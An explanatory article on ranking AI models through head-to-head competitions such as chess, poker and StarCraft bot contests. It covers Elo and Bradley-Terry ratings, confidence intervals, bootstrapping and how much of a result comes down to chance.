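# Head-to-head competitions between AI agents: ratings, chance and what a win shows about capability

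## What is a head-to-head agent competition, and why rank models this way?

A head-to-head agent competition sets two AI models against each other at the same game or task and records which did better. Organisers repeat the contest with many pairs of models and use the results to rank them. Developers, researchers and journalists treat the ranking as evidence of which models are more capable. One large example is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions. It opened with chess in August 2025. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it ranked 39 models over ten games.

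A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To play a game, it needs a harness, which is software that describes the state of play to the model, passes the model's reply on to the game, and sets its tools, retries and time limits. A model that acts step by step through a harness is an agent. The details of the harness can decide results. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes chess games in which the model gets the position and all earlier moves as text, but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, the harness tells the model only that the move was invalid. The model has three retries, and if the last one also fails, it loses the game. In the same team's poker games, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check or a fold, so the model loses at most that hand.

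A game is one play from start to finish (called an "episode" in some papers), and a match is a series of games between the same two entrants. But usage varies, and Google often calls a single game a "match" in its announcements. In a round robin, every entrant plays every other. Ten entrants make 45 pairs, so playing 40 games per pair takes 1,800 games. In a knockout, the loser of each match drops out, so eight entrants need only seven matches, and half of them play just one match.

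Knockout tournaments are entertaining to watch but rank competitors poorly. Google streamed an eight-model chess knockout for the 2025 launch, but said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that the final ranking would come from a separate round robin, in which every model plays every other. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues likewise use brackets for publicity and base their analysis on the round robin.

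The pool is the set of entrants whose results go into a ranking. Large pools are expensive. Plomecka and colleagues estimate that a full schedule for their 39 models would have taken 384,200 games and about $3.8 million in model fees. They scheduled fewer games between models whose order was already clear, which reduced the total to 147,015 games and about $1.4 million.

### Three formats

Competitions differ in what competes. In Game Arena's chess, the model chooses every move itself, without a chess engine or other tool. Each pair of models plays 40 games, with each model playing White in 20, to cancel the advantage of moving first. A game can last dozens of moves, so the result depends on tracking the board accurately as well as finding good moves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that their weaker entrants proposed more illegal moves as games went on.

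A model can also compete by writing a program that plays for it. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models one hour to write a C++ bot for the real-time strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. During the hour, a model could compile its code, run practice games against existing bots and read summaries of those games. When time ran out, the harness took whatever code there was, and the model had no further part in the contest. The 62 bots then played a round robin, with six games between each pair. Ten models wrote 50 of the bots, nine were competitive bots by human programmers, and three were simple demonstration bots.

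McPheeters had each model write five bots and reported the average. This matters because a million games between two bots would measure those two programs very precisely but wouldn't show whether either model could write another bot as good.

The format with the largest audience is a vote on models' answers rather than a game. On Arena, which began as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena's *FAQ* says that the models' names appear only after the vote, and that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users when it took its present name in January 2026. A language model can also judge the answers in place of a human voter. Either way, the method borrows its pairings and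 rating formula from sport, but a win is the judge's opinion, because no rule settles which answer was better. Arena's visitors also decide what the models are tested on, since they choose the requests.

### Why developers turned to competition

The usual way to compare models is a benchmark, which scores every model on the same fixed set of questions. Benchmarks develop two problems over time.

One is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models and are close to the highest yet reached. They took 60 language benchmarks, compared the gap between the first and fifth model on each with the gap that noise alone might produce, and found high or very high saturation in 29. That count is rough because it depends partly on their settings. To keep the biggest tests from dominating,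 they treated a test of 10,000 questions as though it had 100, which makes the noise look larger. Under other settings, most benchmarks moved into a different band of saturation, usually a neighbouring one, while their order stayed much the same. It is still fairly safe to say that many well-known tests no longer separate the leading models.

The other problem is contamination. Models learn from so much text that published test questions end up in it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes two examples in its literature review. Deng and colleagues removed answer options from questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4 supplied the exact missing wording 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems that matched the difficulty of a popular older set, and some families of models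 scored up to 13% lower on the new ones.

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious remedy for leaks, but it may not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though their sample included only four private ones, so they would probably have missed a modest difference.

Competition can avoid both problems. Opponents get harder to beat as models improve, so a contest need not reach a maximum score the way a fixed set of questions can. Each game also produces its own positions, so there is no answer key to leak. In a game such as chess, the rules decide who won, which is an advantage over voting. Voting also supplies fresh material, but it relies on judges who, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out, apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers.

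These are good reasons, but the people who run the competitions sometimes overstate them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the depth of games rules out rote memorisation. Chess openings, though, are among the most thoroughly documented sequences in any game, so a model could memorise them. The team noticed that its models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, and responded with a second version of the contest in which each game starts from one of 20 popular openings.

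There is also a limit to how hard some games can get. The suite that Plomecka and colleagues use includes checkers, which ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and Four in a Row, where the player who moves first can force a win. Two models that had mastered either game would be as hard to rank as two that scored 100% on an exam.

### A result is relative to the opponent

A drawback of ranking models by competition is that a 70% win rate means very little unless one knows who the opponents were, whereas a score of 70% on a fixed test means the same thing whoever else takes it.

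The same goes for a rating, which is a number fitted to the results so that the gap between two entrants' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Plomecka and colleagues state that their ratings depend on the model pool, the choice of games and the individual matches played. In their tables, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked first with 310.6 points in a pool of 23 models, but fifth with 283.6 points in a pool of 39. Its rank fell because stronger models had joined. The drop in points is harder to attribute, since the organisers had also rerun some of the models under an updated harness.

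An agent can win a competition and still play badly if its opponents are weak. OpenAI's o3 won the 2025 chess knockout, but Chessdom, a chess news site, reported its estimated rating on the human scale as 1686, roughly that of a club player. Google acknowledged in its launch post that specialised chess programs such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model of the time.

Opponents that never change give ratings a fixed reference point. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had their models play Stockfish at several strength settings to estimate where each would rank among chess engines. They warn that the estimate is less reliable for models outside the range of those settings. McPheeters bases the StarCraft scale on existing programs, with the weakest demonstration bot at 0 and the strongest human-written bot at 100. A model's score on that scale is still relative, but later models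 can be measured against the same bots.

### Three claims in one headline

The end of the 2025 knockout reached the public through reports such as the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*, which described a final held "to crown the best artificial intelligence (AI) chess player" and recalled that technology companies have long used chess to assess what computers can do. The headline named a company, OpenAI, and a family of models, xAI's Grok, where the players were two particular models, o3 and Grok 4. Even with the names put right, a reader could come away with any of three beliefs:

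- o3 won this match.
- o3 would win most such matches against Grok 4.
- o3 is a more capable model than Grok 4.

Only the win itself is a matter of record. Anyone can check it against the list of games.

The claim that o3 would usually win is a prediction about games nobody has played. It can be false even if the match was fair and the score correct, because the weaker side sometimes wins a short series. It also applies only to matches with the same harness, time limits and settings for how much each model computes before it moves.

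The claim about capability needs a reason to think that whatever wins chess games under these conditions also helps with other work, and more chess games cannot provide one. In the 2026 tournaments that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished first at chess but lost chips at poker over about 180,000 hands. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won the most at poker and came fourth at chess. The samples are large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. Each model was better than the other at one game, so neither result alone would have justified calling either model more capable in general.

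### Standard error and confidence interval

Because chance affects results, a model that won a match may not be likely to win again. There is a standard way to measure the effect of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions. The same idea applies to games. The 40 games that two models played are a sample of all the games they might have played under the same conditions, and another 40 would have given a somewhat different score.

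The standard error measures how far a win rate typically differs from its long-run value for this reason alone. For independent games that end in a win or a loss, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of games won and n is the number of games. If two models split 40 games evenly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 8 percentage points. Draws count as half a win and make scores vary less, so this formula overstates the uncertainty when there are many draws.

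Miller calculates the usual 95% confidence interval as the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the even 40-game match, the interval runs from about 35% to 65%, so the level score is compatible with one model being nearly a two-to-one favourite.

The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular range contains the true value. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in *What are confidence intervals?* that if someone drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

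Researchers often leave these calculations out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Competitions have a somewhat better record than question-and-answer tests. Miller credits Chatbot Arena with popularizing confidence intervals when most scores on those tests still appeared without them.

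## How are results turned into a ranking?

A win rate describes one pair of models, but a pool of 39 models has 741 pairs, and readers want a single list. The simplest list sorts models by the share of their games they won. This works in a full round robin, but not when some pairs play more games than others. In Plomecka and colleagues' tournament, pairs within 40 rating points played about 96% of their allotted games, while pairs at least 500 points apart played about 16%. A strong model therefore played many more games against each close rival than against each weak opponent, which pulls its raw win share towards 50%.

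Ratings solve this by taking the strength of opponents into account. The two main ways to calculate them are to update them after every game and to fit them to all the games together.

### The Elo formula

Most rankings of AI models use a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

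The expected score is the share of the match points that A should score against B. It depends only on the difference between their ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 rating points gives about 64%, and a lead of 200 gives about 76%. A lead of 400 gives odds of 10 to 1, or about 91%.

After each game, the organiser adjusts A's rating by the rule

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is what A actually scored. *SciArena*, a platform for comparing models' answers to scientific questions, uses the common convention of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, as *SciArena* (2025) sets out. K controls how far one game can move a rating. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the usual chess values as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

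Suppose A has 1500 points, B has 1400, and K is 32. A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 11.5 points, and B loses the same amount. If B wins, A loses about 20.5 points to B, because the result was more surprising. If they draw, A loses about 4.5 points to B, because A was expected to score more than half.

### The same results in a different order

With a running update, the final ratings depend on the order of the games as well as on who won them. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and A wins 12 of their 20 games. If A loses the first eight games and then wins twelve in a row, A finishes 180 points ahead, at about 1590 to B's 1410. If A wins the first twelve and then loses eight, A finishes 69 points behind, at about 1465 to B's 1535.

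These extreme orders were chosen to make the effect obvious. But in any order, each update pulls the ratings towards the latest result, so the influence of earlier games fades.

In an early study of how the order of games affects language models' ratings, Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 games between two models, shuffled the results many times, and recalculated the ratings for each order. When the better model had a 60% chance of winning each game, the order made little difference. When the chance was close to 50%, a single ordering could rank the weaker model first, and a larger K made this worse. Human votes on real models showed the same pattern. Ratings were steady for two Flan-T5 models with a 64–36 split, and volatile for two Dolly models with a 51–49 split.

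This is unfortunate because people most need a ranking when two models are close. Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders. Averaging removes most of the effect of order, but not the luck in the games themselves. A model whose true win rate is 51% will still lose a 1,000-game series about one time in four, and reshuffling those games cannot show that it was the better model.

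The order of results also affected ratings on a live leaderboard. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reports that when Chatbot Arena recalculated its ratings with the votes in reverse order, the ratings shifted substantially.

### Fitting all the games at once

The alternative is to find the set of ratings that best fits the whole record. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that each entrant has a fixed strength and that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two entrants' strengths. On the Elo scale, the formula for that chance is the same as the expected-score formula above.

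For any proposed set of ratings, one can calculate how probable the recorded results would have been. This probability is the likelihood. Multiplying thousands of probabilities gives a tiny number, so people work with its logarithm:

log L = Σ w_ij × log p_ij,

where w_ij is the number of times i beat j, p_ij is the chance of that result under the proposed ratings, and the sum runs over every ordered pair. The best-fitting ratings are those that make log L as large as possible. Because log L is a sum over games, shuffling the games does not change it.

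*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that an Elo update is a small step towards the maximum of the same likelihood that a batch fit maximises, calculated from one game. K sets the size of the step. With a fixed K, the ratings never settle, because each new game shifts them towards its own result. A batch fit uses all the games in every step and repeats until the ratings stop changing.

When the ratings fit the results as well as possible, each entrant's predicted points total equals its actual total. If a model's predicted total were 30 and it had scored 34, raising its rating would improve the fit.

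### A worked example

Three models play 20 games per pair. A beats B 12–8, B beats C 15–5, and A beats C 16–4. In total, A has 28 points, B has 23 and C has 9.

Plomecka and colleagues use a standard method to find the best ratings for their leaderboard. It gives each model a positive strength γ, so that the chance of i beating j is γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). All strengths start at 1. On each pass, the method takes each of a model's opponents, divides the number of games the two played by their combined strength, and adds up the results. The model's new strength is its total points divided by that sum.

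On the first pass, every combined strength is 2, so each model's divisor is 20/2 + 20/2 = 20. The new strengths are 28/20 = 1.4 for A, 1.15 for B and 0.45 for C. A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a strength. Shifting the ratings so that C is at 0 puts B at 163 and A at 197. The second pass uses the new strengths and puts B at 187 and A at 236. Further passes make smaller changes, and the ratings settle at 0 for C, 184 for B and 249 for A.

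| Pair | Fitted lead | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65 | 59.2% | 60% |
| B against C | 184 | 74.3% | 75% |
| A against C | 249 | 80.7% | 80% |

The recorded results are nearly a thousand times as probable under these ratings as they would be if the three models were equal.

The predictions are close but not exact, because no set of ratings fits all three results perfectly. A's 12–8 score against B implies a lead of 70 points, and B's 15–5 score against C implies a lead of 191. Together, these imply that A leads C by 261 points, but A's 16–4 score against C implies a lead of only 241. The fitted lead of 249 is a compromise. Chance could easily produce a disagreement this small, but a fit gives each model a single number even when the disagreements are large and not due to chance.

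### Why a batch fit suits models

Running updates give more weight to recent games, which suits human players because they improve. A beginner's games from last year are a poor guide to how well that person plays today. Running updates also need no central record, since two players can work out their new ratings from their old ones. Sites where people play each other tend to use them. Board Game Arena, for example, updates a modified Elo rating after every game.

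A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from one game to the next unless its harness gives it some memory, so its first game is as informative as its last. The organisers also have every result on file. In the blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, which then ran the site, gives these reasons for switching from running Elo to the Bradley–Terry model. It had first tried to find a value of K that would keep ratings stable while letting new models climb quickly, and had then averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orders of the games. The site, now called Arena, still uses Bradley–Terry fits for its leaderboards and has published the code.

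The batch fit is only appropriate if each entrant stays the same, and a company can change the model behind a product without announcing it. LMSYS originally counted two versions of GPT-4 as one entrant, and separated them when it changed its method. The March 2023 version was then rated 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS did not conclude that the newer model was worse, because the site's visitors or their requests might also have changed over the summer.

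The harness is part of the entrant too, so Plomecka and colleagues enter a model as a new competitor when its harness changes. After one harness upgrade, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 46 points to 147 on a scale they kept as steady as they could. Pooling its games from before and after the upgrade would have produced a rating that was accurate for neither version.

In practice, choosing the batch fit over Elo averaged over many orders usually makes little difference. LMSYS found that the two methods gave very similar ratings and almost the same ranking. Liu and colleagues compared them on 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes and also found close agreement, except among a few models of similar strength. Averaged Elo put Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while the batch fit reversed them. Liu and colleagues argue that the batch fit was right, because Koala had benefited from many wins over weak opponents. They may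 be right, but there were only about 23 votes per pair of models, too few to be confident about two models that close. A stronger reason to use the batch fit is that it gives one answer from one set of results, without anyone having to choose K or an order.

### Draws

The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for draws. The usual solution is to count each draw as half a win and half a loss, so 10 wins, 6 draws and 4 losses count as 13 wins and 7 losses. Both LMSYS and Plomecka et al. do this.

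The drawback is that the ratings then don't show how often games are drawn. Two models that draw all 20 games against each other get equal ratings, and so do two that win 10 each. For a game such as checkers, where perfect play leads to a draw, a reader might want to know which happened.

A more detailed model adds a draw parameter, usually written ν. In the version due to the statistician Roger Davidson, the chance of a draw is

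ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + ν),

where Δ is the difference in strength, measured in units of about 174 Elo points. Plomecka and colleagues used this version to simulate tournaments, with ν set at 0.35 in one set of trials. Leaving aside any advantage from moving first, equally strong models would then draw about 15% of their games, and models 400 points apart about 9%. The extra parameter lets the model predict wins, draws and losses separately. Plomecka and colleagues nevertheless used the half-win rule for their actual leaderboard, which is reasonable when the aim is only to put models in order.

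### Fixing the scale

Adding 1,000 points to every rating doesn't change the differences between ratings, so it doesn't change the predictions. This means the data can't determine where the scale begins, and someone has to choose. Making that choice is called anchoring. Citing a theorem that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929, Liu and colleagues note that, given enough data, the likelihood has at most one maximum once one entrant's rating is fixed.

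The worked example placed C at 0. Placing the average at 1500 instead would give A 1605, B 1540 and C 1356. These higher numbers look more impressive, but they contain the same information.

Organisers fix the rating scale in different ways. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had 18 models set programming puzzles for one another, and fixed the rating of Claude Haiku 4.5, the first model alphabetically, at 1000. Their table therefore shows no uncertainty for that rating. They measured every other model relative to Claude Haiku 4.5, so the uncertainty about its strength appears in the other models' intervals.

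For a single set of results, Plomecka and colleagues set the weakest model's rating to 0. Adding a weaker model would then raise every other model's rating, so when they expanded from 23 models to 39, they instead kept the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant.

### Attaching uncertainty

A rating calculated from a sample of games needs an interval, just as a win rate does. One way to calculate it uses the curvature of the log-likelihood, log L, plotted against one model's rating. If the curve has a sharp peak, a small change in the rating makes the recorded results much less probable, so the interval is narrow. If the top is nearly flat, many ratings explain the results about equally well, so the interval is wide.

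With several models, the curvatures form a table called the Hessian. Its inverse, C, gives an approximate variance for each rating, and also shows how the errors in two ratings move together. The variance of the difference between A and B is then

V_AB = C_AA + C_BB − 2C_AB.

In the worked example, A leads B by 65 points, with a standard error of about 68. The 95% interval for the lead therefore runs from −68 to 198. A ranks first, but B could still be the better model. The interval for A's lead over C runs from about 100 to 398, so that order is reasonably secure.

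When all the games are fitted together, games against C also help to compare A with B. With only the 20 games between A and B, the standard error would have been about 79 points instead of 68. The improvement is larger when there are many shared opponents, but it assumes that results against C are a good guide to how A and B will do against each other.

Games between evenly matched agents are the most informative because they add the most to the curvature. Each game adds p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one side wins. An even game adds 0.25, and a game with a 91% favourite adds about 0.08, so it takes about three of the lopsided games to learn as much about a rating difference as from one even game.

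The other common method is the bootstrap. The organiser draws a new set of games at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and fits the ratings again. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval. Plomecka and colleagues used the curvature to decide which games to schedule, and 500 bootstrap repetitions to calculate the published intervals. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 424 points and an interval from 416 to 432.

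Shuffling the order of games, as in averaged Elo, measures how sensitive the running update is to order. It can't replace the bootstrap, which estimates how much the ratings would vary if the models played a fresh set of games. LMSYS calculated confidence intervals from its shuffled ratings and later said they were too wide.

The bootstrap can also give intervals that are too narrow if the organiser resamples results from the same play separately. Plomecka and colleagues use a suite in which two games have two players on each side, so one play produces four pairings of opponents. When they treated these as four separate results, the average interval shrank from 13.8 points to 12.7, which overstated the precision because the four results were not independent.

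Intervals are often widest at the ends of a ranking, because very strong and very weak models have many lopsided games. When a model wins nearly every game, it is clearly strong, but it is hard to tell from the results how much stronger it is than the rest. Henniger and Poesia gave GPT-5.4, their top model, a rating of 1746, with an interval from 118 points below that to 213 points above. Many models in the middle of their table had margins of 80 to 100 points.

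To judge whether one model is better than another, one needs a confidence interval for the difference between them, because their separate intervals do not directly show this. Plomecka and colleagues could separate 691 of their 741 pairs of models using such intervals, but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The broad order was therefore clear, but the order of most neighbours was uncertain. To show this uncertainty, Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's position, which gives the best and worst rank the model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals.

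### Entrants with few games

A batch fit can't give a finite rating to a newcomer that has won all of its games, because a higher rating always makes those wins more probable. If the newcomer has lost every game, its best-fitting rating is negative infinity.

The remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for ratings far from the middle of the pool. The penalty has the same effect as a prior, which here is an assumption, made before seeing any results, that most entrants are fairly close to average. Plomecka and colleagues include this penalty in the fit they use for scheduling. With their setting, a newcomer that won all three of its games against average opponents would be rated about 150 points above the middle, and one that won all thirty would be rated about 420 points above. The penalty stays the same as games accumulate, so the evidence gradually outweighs it.

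This is sensible, but it can make a ranking look odd. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) ranked 49 models at a seven-player game in which agents vote one another out. The prior gave every model an expected skill of 1. GPT-5.4-pro lost the only game it played and received an estimated skill of 0.89, which placed it 20th, just ahead of a Gemini 2.5 Pro model that had played 281 games. GPT-5.4-pro's rank mostly reflected the prior. Its wide interval, from 0.02 to 3.35, showed how little evidence there was, but a reader who looked only at the ranks would have missed this.

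The organisers of a contest for bots that play Reconnaissance Blind Chess, a chess variant with hidden pieces, are more cautious. Under their *Ranking Protocol*, a bot needs ten ranked games to appear on the live leaderboard. They also subtract a fifth of the bot's confidence bound from its estimated rating, so that it can't reach the top through a few lucky wins. The deduction is larger for bots with few games, and the organisers expect a rating to rise by about 20 points between the 10th and the 100th game just because the deduction shrinks.

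### Other rating methods

Elo's running update gives each player a rating but no measure of how reliable it is. Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman developed for chess, adds a measure of uncertainty to each rating. The uncertainty falls as the player plays more games and rises during a long absence. A result moves an uncertain rating further than a well-established one. Lichess, a large online chess site, uses the later version, Glicko-2.

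TrueSkill, from Microsoft, also keeps an uncertainty for each player, and can estimate individual skills from team results or games with many players. Both methods are useful when people come and go and their skill changes. For models with fixed weights and a complete record of games, fitting all the games at once and bootstrapping already gives the uncertainty, so these methods add less.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to finishing orders. Each player has a strength, and the chance of coming first is that player's strength divided by the total for everyone in the game. The same rule, applied to the remaining players, gives the chance of coming second. If three players have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the first wins with probability 3/6 and the second then comes next with probability 2/3, so the chance of that exact order is 1/3. With only two players, the model is identical to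 Bradley–Terry.

Murphy used a version that counts only the winner. GPT-5.5 had an estimated skill of 5.64 and GPT-5.2 had 3.10, which implies that GPT-5.5 would win about 64% of the time if only those two were compared. That is a lead of roughly 100 points on the Elo scale. Counting only the winner leaves out who nearly won, and Murphy notes that estimating skills this way takes more games.

A game with more than two players can also be broken into pairs. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, did this for a collection of social games with up to six players. They counted the higher-scoring agent in each pair as the winner and fitted a regularised Bradley–Terry model to the results. Each model's 1,012 plays of the competitive games produced about 3,700 pairwise results. This uses more information from each play than recording the winner alone, but the pairs from one play are not independent,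 so anyone calculating intervals should resample whole plays, as with the team games above.

The same approach can produce separate ratings for different roles, which reveal differences that a single rating would hide. In Resistance, a game in which hidden spies try to sabotage a group, He and colleagues rated GPT-5-mini at 1296 when it played for the group and 1076 when it played as a spy.

### What a rating does not say

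Since zero is arbitrary, a rating on its own doesn't show how well a model plays. In the chess results of Plomecka and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1648 means that it is 1,648 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weakest model in the pool. On the scale used for human players, 1648 would be the level of a decent club player. OpenAI's o3 is rated 931 in these results, but Chessdom estimated its rating on the human scale at 1686.

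Ratings from different pools are not comparable either. GPT-5.5 has 284 points in the ten-game ranking of Plomecka and colleagues and 1445 in the puzzle contest of Henniger and Poesia. The gap between two models' ratings doesn't depend on where a scale sets its zero, but gaps still can't be compared across these contests because the tasks and opponents were different. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 76 points in the first ranking and trails it by 301 in the second.

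Rating comparisons can fail even within one project, as happened when Plomecka and colleagues enlarged their pool. The 15 unchanged models kept the same average by construction, but their individual ratings shifted, from a fall of 27 points for GPT-5.5 to a rise of 19 points for another model. GPT-5.5's interval moved from 302–319 to 277–290, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If one number fully described each model, adding opponents would have left the gaps between the old models roughly unchanged.

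## How much of one result is chance?

A confidence interval shows how much chance affects a set of results, but not where the chance comes from. The source matters because different kinds of luck need different remedies, and playing more games helps with only some of them.

### The deal

In poker, much of the luck comes from the cards. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured how much results vary by having a program play a million hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em against itself. This is two-player poker where a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. The program's true average was zero, since it was playing itself, but the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 26 chips, or 13 big blinds. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

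Poker players quote win rates in big blinds per 100 hands. If hands are independent, the standard error of a win rate over n hands is 1,300/√n in those units.

| Hands played | Standard error (big blinds per 100 hands) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | ±254 |
| 3,800 | 21 | ±41 |
| 20,000 | 9 | ±18 |

For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). Even 20,000 hands would often be too few to show that such a player was better than an average opponent. The 3,800 hands in the table is roughly the number each model played in PokerBattle, an online contest between nine language models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues cite that contest as an example of too small a sample.

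These figures come from one program playing itself, so they should be checked against other matches. In 2015, the poker program Claudico lost to professionals by just over 9 big blinds per 100 hands in an 80,000-hand match. The formula gives a standard error of 4.6, so the loss was about two standard errors. Burch and colleagues likewise describe the result as on the edge of statistical significance.

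The formula also roughly fits language models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish intervals based on about 180,000 hands per model. These imply a spread per 100 hands of about 130 big blinds for Claude Opus 4.5, the same as for the program. The spread is nearer 90 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which folded often, and about 260 for Grok 4, which re-raised far more than any other model. An aggressive model plays for bigger pots, so luck affects its results more.

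GPT-5.2 won that tournament by 47 big blinds per 100 hands. With a spread of 130, a player whose true advantage was that large would still finish behind in about 36% of 100-hand sessions.

Chess has no deal, and the better player wins much more reliably. *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) measures the role of chance by the spread of players' ratings, which is wider when skill decides more of the games. When chance decides most games, even the best players win only a little more than half, so everyone's ratings are close together. On this measure, poker involved about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided three-quarters of the games.

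Plomecka and colleagues' published ratings show a similar contrast. Twenty-eight of their models played both chess and poker, where 100 hands count as one game. Those models' ratings have a standard deviation of about 414 points in chess and 85 in poker. A model rated one standard deviation above its opponent therefore has an expected score of 92% in a game of chess, but only 62% in 100 hands of poker.

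Chance may not explain the whole difference. The poker ratings would also be close together if the models were about equally good at poker. The comparison depends on what counts as a game. If one game were 1,000 hands, luck would matter less and the poker ratings would spread out.

### The first move

Moving first is a small advantage in chess but a large one in some other games. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. Plomecka and colleagues cite data in which the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 Dark Hex games. Between equal players, that is equivalent to a head start of about 80 rating points.

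Letting each model move first in half of the games, as Game Arena does in chess, balances the advantage of moving first. This isn't possible in a series with an odd number of games. If two equally good models play a best-of-three series of Dark Hex, the one that moves first in the first and third games wins the series about 56% of the time.

Letting each model move first in half the games removes an unfair advantage, but it can't make a game more informative. If two models have both learned the first player's winning line in Four in a Row, they will split their games evenly, even if one is much better in other positions.

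Analysts also need to account for who moved first when calculating intervals. Plomecka and colleagues do this by resampling the games in which one model moved first separately from those in which the other did. When they ignored the distinction as a check, the average interval on their leaderboard widened from 13.8 points to 14.6, because some resamples gave one model more first moves than the other and so added variation that was absent from the real schedule.

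### The model's own randomness

A language model usually picks each piece of its output at random from a set of weighted options, so it can play different moves in the same position. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues left this randomness at each provider's default setting.

In chess, the main source of luck is the model's own inconsistency. A model that finds the right move 19 times out of 20 will sometimes miss it in the position that decides the game. After 40 games against each of ten opponents, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's chess rating of 1325 still had an interval from 1217 to 1428. One-sided games account for part of that width, but a rating can be quite uncertain even in a game without cards or dice.

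Switching the randomness off would not solve the problem. If two models always gave the same reply to the same position, a 40-game match would consist of two games, one with each model as White, each repeated 20 times. The score would look very consistent but would be weak evidence of how the models would do in other positions. Game Arena's second chess contest guards against this by starting from 20 different openings. Each is played twice, with the colours swapped, which gives 40 different games even if neither model varies its play.

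The practical remedy is to play more games, ideally from varied starting positions.

### The program an agent happened to write

When models compete by writing programs, chance also affects how good each program is. A model writing a StarCraft bot might choose a good plan on one attempt and leave a serious bug in the next. The same plan or bug then affects every game the bot plays, so McPheeters had each model write five bots.

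Some simple arithmetic shows how much the number of bots can matter. In that tournament, each bot played six games against each of 61 others, or 366 games, so a model's five bots played about 1,830 between them. Suppose, for illustration, that the true win rates of bots by the same model have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single win or loss has a standard deviation of about 50 points. The standard error of the model's average win rate is then

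√(10²/5 + 50²/1,830) ≈ 4.6 points.

Doubling the number of games per bot reduces this only to 4.5. Writing ten bots and playing the same total number of games reduces it to 3.4. Once each bot has played a few hundred games, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of bots.

In a knockout, how far a program gets also depends on which opponents it happens to draw. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025) used the top eight student programs from a knockout held in a university course, in which the programs bid against each other for tasks. It notes that these eight were not necessarily the best. Some of them failed to beat simple baseline programs that members of the laboratory had written.

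### Faults

A provider's service can time out, and a harness can misread a legal move. If organisers notice, they can discard the affected games. Plomecka and colleagues exclude games played in harness sessions they have marked as invalid, and their scheduler prioritises models whose service is working properly.

Discarding games can also bias the result. If a model tends to time out in difficult positions, dropping those games removes the ones it was most likely to lose. Organisers should therefore decide in advance which failures count as losses, as Game Arena does with repeated illegal moves in chess.

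Playing many games averages out occasional faults that affect all models equally, but not a fault that recurs in every game. The bootstrap can't detect a recurring fault, because every resample contains it. When Plomecka and colleagues re-entered eight models with an upgraded harness, all eight ratings rose, by 21 to 101 points. The models' earlier intervals had been only about 16 to 21 points wide. Changes in the pool might explain the smaller rises, since the ratings of unchanged models also moved by up to 27 points, but they can't plausibly explain a rise of 101.

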